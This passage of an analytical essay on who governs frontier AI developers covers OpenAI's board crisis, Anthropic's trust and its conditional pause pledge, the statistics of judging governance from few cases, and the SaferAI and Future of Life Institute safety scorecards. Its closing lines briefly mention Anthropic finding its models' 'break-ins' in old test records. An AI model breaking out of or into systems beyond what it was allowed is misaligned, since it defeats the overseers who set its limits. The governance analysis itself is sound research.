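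*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that citizens who believe the warnings about AI should not leave safety to private arrangements. Every voluntary remedy depends on people who already care about safety. An employee who doubts the warnings can join a company that pays more and ties none of that pay to safety goals, and an investor who doubts them can fund that company. Toner and McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman when they were OpenAI directors, took the same side in The Economist in May 2024, arguing that AI companies must not govern themselves.

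Governments have shortcomings of their own. Fan and Nguyen describe how a group of US senators held nine forums and months of discussions on AI, then published a roadmap in May 2024 that contained no legislation. Tallarita himself has observed that the state attorneys general who enforce charities' duties are too busy and understaffed to do it properly. Fried and Reiter accept that AI changes faster than governments can regulate it, and for that reason they see some potential value in having guardians inside the companies.

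Even a law much stricter than California's or New York's would depend on someone inside the company noticing a danger and reporting it honestly. Regulation therefore can't fully replace internal governance, though it can make ignoring internal warnings more expensive.

### Incentive, information and staying power

Those who fear weak guardians and those who fear reckless ones agree that nobody rewards a guardian for protecting the public. They disagree about whether a guardian without that reward will do too little or act recklessly, and the same board can do both. Ben & Jerry's directors mostly avoided open conflict for twenty years before they started a public fight. Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's directors to be cautious for now, partly because whoever chose them presumably wanted people unlike their predecessors. But nobody can predict who will hold the seats in two decades, so they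 think the risk of recklessness will grow. Tallarita would add outside scrutiny of directors' decisions and rewards for pursuing the social goal, which would help against both dangers if anyone could measure success.

Researchers also disagree about what directors need to know. Fan and Nguyen want a committee of AI safety experts. Tallarita wants the board to have "cognitive distance", meaning that some members see the risks differently from the company's developers. He suspects the board that dismissed Altman had too little of it because so many members were AI experts, and that the businesspeople who replaced them might have too little as well.

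A developer needs both experts and outsiders as directors. An expert is more likely to notice that engineers tested a model without the tools a criminal would use, while an outsider is more likely to ask why a 1% chance of a $400 billion disaster is acceptable. A committee of three may struggle to include both and still have a majority who can follow the technical evidence.

Even guardians with good motives and good information may be unable to hold out against pressure. OpenAI's directors withstood it for five days from staff who could leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's trust faced different obstacles. Before the company listed, some matters needed the support of either an investor-elected director or at least 61% of the board, and the trust's four directors out of seven made up only 57%. Fried and Reiter also list Daniela Amodei, the company's president, among the four directors the trust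 had elected by April 2026. Trustees who wanted to slow the company down could hardly have counted on her to vote against her own management team.

A regulator can withstand financial pressure better than a company's own governance structures because it doesn't need the company's next funding round and its staff don't own the company's shares. This is the strongest argument for public regulation. Regulators have a smaller advantage in information, since they learn most of what they know from the companies.

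### Does it help if only one company holds back?

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies do little for the public, because competitors will take the profitable opportunities those companies give up. In the power-grid example, a $2 billion delay avoids $4 billion of expected harm. But if there's a 75% chance that a competitor will release an equally dangerous model before the fix is ready, and criminals would then use that model instead, the delay avoids only $1 billion of expected harm and no longer seems worth $2 billion.

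If every developer reasons this way, they all release, even though the public would be better off if they all waited. A rule that bound all of them would restore the full $4 billion benefit. This is the best argument for regulation, and it holds even if every company's directors are honest, well informed and devoted to the mission.

However, holding back alone would cost society less than $2 billion, because some of that money would go to the competitor as extra sales. If the competitor gained $1.5 billion, society would lose only $0.5 billion, and the delay would still be worthwhile. The company's shareholders would lose the full $2 billion either way, so directors who put shareholders first would release the model, while those who put the mission first might delay it.

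The size of a company's lead also affects what a safety delay can achieve. A developer that is six months ahead can spend three months fixing a model before any competitor offers the same capability. Without a lead, a developer that delays can still protect its own customers and avoid contributing to harm itself, but it can do little to stop criminals from getting the capability from a competitor.

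### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and attached a condition to its promise to pause when safeguards fell short. Fried and Reiter quote The Wall Street Journal's report that Anthropic would stop pausing work on dangerous models if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) describes the condition slightly differently, saying a pause would depend on whether Anthropic had a significant lead.

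On either account, the reason was competition. The condition follows the same logic as the calculation above. If others already offer the capability, a pause costs Anthropic a lot and protects the public very little. Someone who cared only about safety could accept that argument. But Anthropic decides for itself whether a competitor's model is comparable. Several developers now release models of similar strength, so the exception may apply more often than not.

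People who expected guardians to do too little can fairly say they predicted this, but it is harder to tell whether they were right about the cause. Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round less than two weeks earlier, so it was not short of money that month, although investors in later rounds would still care how fast it moved. There is no public evidence that investors or employees with shares demanded the change.

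*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculated that the trust would gain the right to elect a majority of the board by 2025 at the latest, but the trust still hadn't filled a majority of the seats when the policy changed. The trustees therefore seem to have had more power than they had used. Anthropic's practice was to consult the trust on policy changes, and no trustee is known to have objected. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees lacked the will to resist or agreed that pausing alone was pointless.

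The episode doesn't support the fear that guardians will do too much. It also doesn't show that Anthropic will never stop, since the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks later that year. But Anthropic had originally promised an open-ended pause, which would cost far more, and it weakened that promise.

Fan and Nguyen's proposed safety committee would have had to review the change, and three named experts would have had to give the board an opinion. That might have led to a better explanation, but Anthropic would still have faced the same competitors. California's law would not have prevented the change either, because a developer can rewrite its framework before a promise becomes expensive to keep. Only a rule that also bound Anthropic's competitors would have removed the reason it gave for changing its policy.

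## How much can case studies and scorecards prove?

Anthropic's weaker pledge has several possible explanations, and one company's history can't show which is right. Most research on who controls AI developers relies on such histories. A few scorecards compare more companies, but mainly on what the companies promise.

### What one case can establish

A single case can refute a universal claim. OpenAI's crisis showed that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive cannot always keep him out, and Meta's Oversight Board shows that at least one technology company will let outsiders overrule it.

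A single case can also show how a failure happened. OpenAI's directors held out when investors first complained and gave way only after staff threatened to leave, which suggests that the threat mattered more than the complaints.

Researchers cannot isolate a cause from a single case, though. Several things worked against OpenAI's directors at once, including their own silence and the pending share sale, so nobody can tell whether the board's decision would have stood if one of them had been different. To find out, researchers would need a second company that differed from OpenAI in only one of these ways, and there isn't one.

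A few case studies cannot establish a failure rate, especially when researchers choose them because something went wrong. Suppose twenty companies have ethics boards, and four collapse in public. Researchers write about all four, but about only two of the sixteen that survive. Readers then see four failures in six cases, or 67%, although only 20% of the boards collapsed. The true failure rate could still be above 20%, because some of the surviving boards may have been useless without anyone noticing.

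### Two failures out of two

Fried and Reiter know of only two firms whose investors could not remove the mission guardians, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and they count both as failures. At the usual 95% standard, two failures in two cases are consistent with a true failure rate as low as about 22%. If every such firm has the same probability of failing, *p*, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is *p*². The standard rules out only values of *p* that make this chance less than 5%, and the square root of 0.05 is about 0.22.

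The answer also depends on which companies we include and what we count as a failure. Anthropic's guardians were less well protected under the original design, but we could include the company as one that has not failed so far. If OpenAI's directors mainly wanted honest oversight, we could also decide that its case was not the kind of failure Fried and Reiter have in mind.

| How we count | Failures | Lowest true failure rate that still fits |
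|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI both failed | 2 of 2 | 22% |
| The same, with Anthropic added as a success | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| Only Ben & Jerry's failed | 1 of 2 | 2.5% |
| Five firms, all of which failed (invented) | 5 of 5 | 55% |

It would take five failures in a row to show, by this standard, that most such arrangements fail.

Counting firms also ignores how long each arrangement lasted. Ben & Jerry's directors served for about 21 years before the boycott, and OpenAI's board oversaw a company with outside investors for a little over four years before it dismissed Altman. That makes two failures in roughly 25 years, or about 8% a year. Because this estimate rests on only two failures, the true annual rate could easily be three times as high or one-fifth as high.

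The assumption of independent draws is generous too. Fried and Reiter defined their category after both firms had run into trouble, so the two failures helped shape the category. A fairer test would define the category first and then follow every firm that fits it.

Fried and Reiter have seen only two firms with guardians whom investors cannot remove, so they don't claim that such guardians will always harm investors or defeat their own mission. They accept that these guardians might work elsewhere for a time, or even indefinitely, and say they do not know whether society is better off with them at OpenAI. But they say investors would be unwise to ignore two widely publicised disasters. That seems right, since an investor doesn't need 95% confidence to ask for a lower price. They also predict that few firms will deliberately choose this structure in future, which would leave researchers with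 few new cases to study.

### Authors with a stake

The people who know most about a company often have a stake in how others judge it. Examples include Axon's former board members, the campaigners against OpenAI's conversion, and Fried, who has worked as an expert witness.

Scorecards have the same problem. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. G42 then ranked third of twelve developers overall and second on governance. SaferAI discloses its role and publishes the quotations behind every score, which is a better safeguard than disclosure alone because readers can check each of G42's marks.

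### Court testimony and securities filings

For nearly two years, the public knew about Altman's dismissal mainly from press reports, a podcast interview and a law firm's short summary. Musk's lawsuit then produced sworn evidence, including Sutskever's account of his memo and Kolter's account of the safety committee's delays. Witnesses can face prosecution for lying under oath, and opposing lawyers can challenge them.

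However, lawyers mostly ask about what matters to their claims, so testimony leaves out other facts, such as which models Kolter's committee delayed. The verdict did not supply those facts, because it was based on the time limit for filing the claims.

Securities filings have settled more questions about legal powers. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter could say only that the full details of the clause allowing stockholders to remove Anthropic's trustees were not public. In October, the company's registration statement set out its classes of shares and their votes. Such a document is more reliable than a blog post because a company can be liable for misleading investors in it. But a filing describes what trustees may do and gives little evidence of whether they would. Even on the legal powers, readers have had to piece together who controls the trust's fourth board seat.

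Court filings can also be wrong. According to evidence the Future of Life Institute compiled for its December 2025 scorecard, xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation when it sued OpenAI in November 2024 and again in May 2025, long after it had dropped that status. A lawyer's description of a client is not testimony, so researchers should check it against the public register.

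### What experts wanted in 2023

Before developers had published safety frameworks to compare, researchers asked experts what the companies should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent 50 statements to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit it. On average, respondents agreed with every statement.

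The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It came out several months before Anthropic published the first framework of this kind and before OpenAI's crisis. The researchers selected whom to survey, nearly half of those people did not reply, and respondents could agree with a statement without having to act on it.

Still, the survey influenced *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, many of whose criteria include practices that the experts had supported. Developers had been slower to commit to these practices. Anthropic scored highest on letting third parties repeat its capability tests, with 50%, followed by OpenAI with 25%.

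### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

SaferAI published its study in December 2025 and later revised it. It covers the twelve companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework and then did so. The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

Each criterion has a checklist. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, one that partly addresses it gets 25%, and an exemplary one gets 100%. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others checked that they had scored the companies consistently.

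Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Governance scores ranged from 7% to 49%, with a median of 20%. The table gives the results on who decides and who checks.

| What the framework should provide | Highest score | The other developers |
|---|---|---|
| A board committee that oversees AI risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%, the rest 10% or less |
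| A risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | Meta 25%, Amazon 10%, the rest zero |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Three at 25%, eight at zero |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven at zero |
| External audit or review | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50%, the rest 25% or less |
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead | Six developers, 75% | Four more at 50% or above |

Most developers describe how they will make a decision, but few name anyone independent who can challenge it. A company that copied the best existing answer to every governance question would score 75%, far above the median. SaferAI suggests that good practices exist but companies have not adopted them. That is plausible, since banks have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. But some of the best answers come from companies that don't build the most capable models, and a company that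 doesn't expect to have a dangerous model can easily promise to stop one.

The board scores also show that a high mark can mean little. Naver, a South Korean internet company, received 90% because its framework gives the final decision to the board or a risk committee. OpenAI received the same score. The two frameworks are about equally clear, but only OpenAI has offered evidence, in Kolter's testimony, that directors have used this power.

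### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

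Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed.

The governance and accountability area has four indicators. One covers whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. The other three cover how much of its whistleblowing policy the company publishes, how good the policy is, and whether employees can safely use it. A developer could therefore do well in this area even if nobody on its board could stop a release. But elsewhere the experts found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' agreement, and they urged OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group.

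Scorecards can rely on thin evidence about legal structure. For the December 2025 edition of its scorecard, the Future of Life Institute gave its experts several paragraphs on the legal structures of OpenAI and Anthropic, but described Meta only as a "for-profit company" and did not mention that Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

Each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed. This matters most for small differences, such as Z.ai's overall score of 0.88 against Alibaba Cloud's 0.87. Editions are also hard to compare, because the institute added two indicators and one expert for this one. The new indicators cover safety incidents and military work, so they may have contributed to some of the lower grades.

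Two other indicators reflect the institute's own interests. Companies get credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Both indicators belong to the information-sharing area, so they don't affect the governance grade.

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for some indicators, since Mistral lets users download and modify its models and can hardly stop them from removing safeguards. But it doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance, because a company with open models can publish a whistleblowing policy as easily as any other.

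### Do the scorecards agree?

Five companies appear in both scorecards.

| Developer | SaferAI, overall | Index, safety frameworks | SaferAI, governance | Index, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 35% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 12% | C- |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 15% | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | 16% | F |

SaferAI's and the Future of Life Institute's rankings of companies on safety frameworks differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, which SaferAI separates by one percentage point. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the rankings were independent. The Institute's own experts chose its grades, but the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence.

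On governance, where the two scorecards overlap less in what they measure, they agree on the ranks of Anthropic and OpenAI but put the other three companies in opposite orders. The rank correlation is 0.6. Two random orderings of five companies would agree at least that well about one time in six, so we cannot learn much from this agreement.

A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI rated them almost equally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that other scorecards also count safety research and reports on individual models, whereas it counts only the promises in a company's safety framework. None of these rankings can show on its own whether a company is safe, because they measure different things that may or may not be correlated.

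The scorecards also differ in how they treat companies that haven't published a framework. SaferAI scored only companies with a framework, so it gave no score to Mistral, which had promised one but not published it. The institute gave Mistral a failing grade in that area. If SaferAI had given zeros to the six companies that broke the Seoul promise, its median score would have dropped from 18% to about 13%.

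### What published promises leave out

A company's conduct can be better than its published framework suggests. In an earlier framework, Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might review a model. In the next version, it referred only to an "appropriate governance function", and SaferAI lowered its score for advice and challenge. But at least two of those councils were still active in 2025. The public had less information about the review process, but the company may have reviewed its models as carefully as before.

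A framework can also go out of date. SaferAI gave Anthropic 25% for board oversight partly because its May 2025 policy mentioned no risk committee, but Anthropic's board now has one. SaferAI also finished its assessment before Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, so the company's score doesn't reflect that change.

A company's conduct can also be worse than its promises. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its tests, although it had committed to sharing the results. The Future of Life Institute concluded that public statements by several companies' leaders are an unreliable guide to what the companies do. Its index takes some account of conduct. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

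California law may make framework scores harder to interpret. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to replace "we will" with "we may". That would lower the company's score even if its staff behaved as before.

### Data that would allow better studies

Researchers most need records of individual decisions. For each major release, a company could report who reviewed the model, whether anyone asked for a delay, who had the final say and how long the review took. It could withhold the technical details.

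Such records would help with the shortage of companies, because each company makes many decisions. Suppose boards with a veto delay 30% of releases and boards without one delay 10%. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 62 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each company had one major release every 110 days, six companies of each kind would supply that many in a little over three years. In practice it would take longer, because decisions within one company tend to resemble each other.

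A delay can be a mistake, so outside testers would also have to examine a random sample of the delayed and undelayed models. Otherwise a board that delayed harmless models would look better than one that correctly approved them without delay.

Other improvements would take less work. Companies could publish every version of their frameworks with reasons for each change, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy in 2026. The Future of Life Institute could publish its experts' individual grades without their names. Researchers could register new boards and trusts as soon as they are created, and define failure in advance, so that studies would also include those that attract little attention.

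Companies that search harder for accidents will find more, so researchers can't compare companies by accident counts alone. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins by searching its old test records, and a company that never searched would report none. Researchers would also need to know how many records each company had checked.
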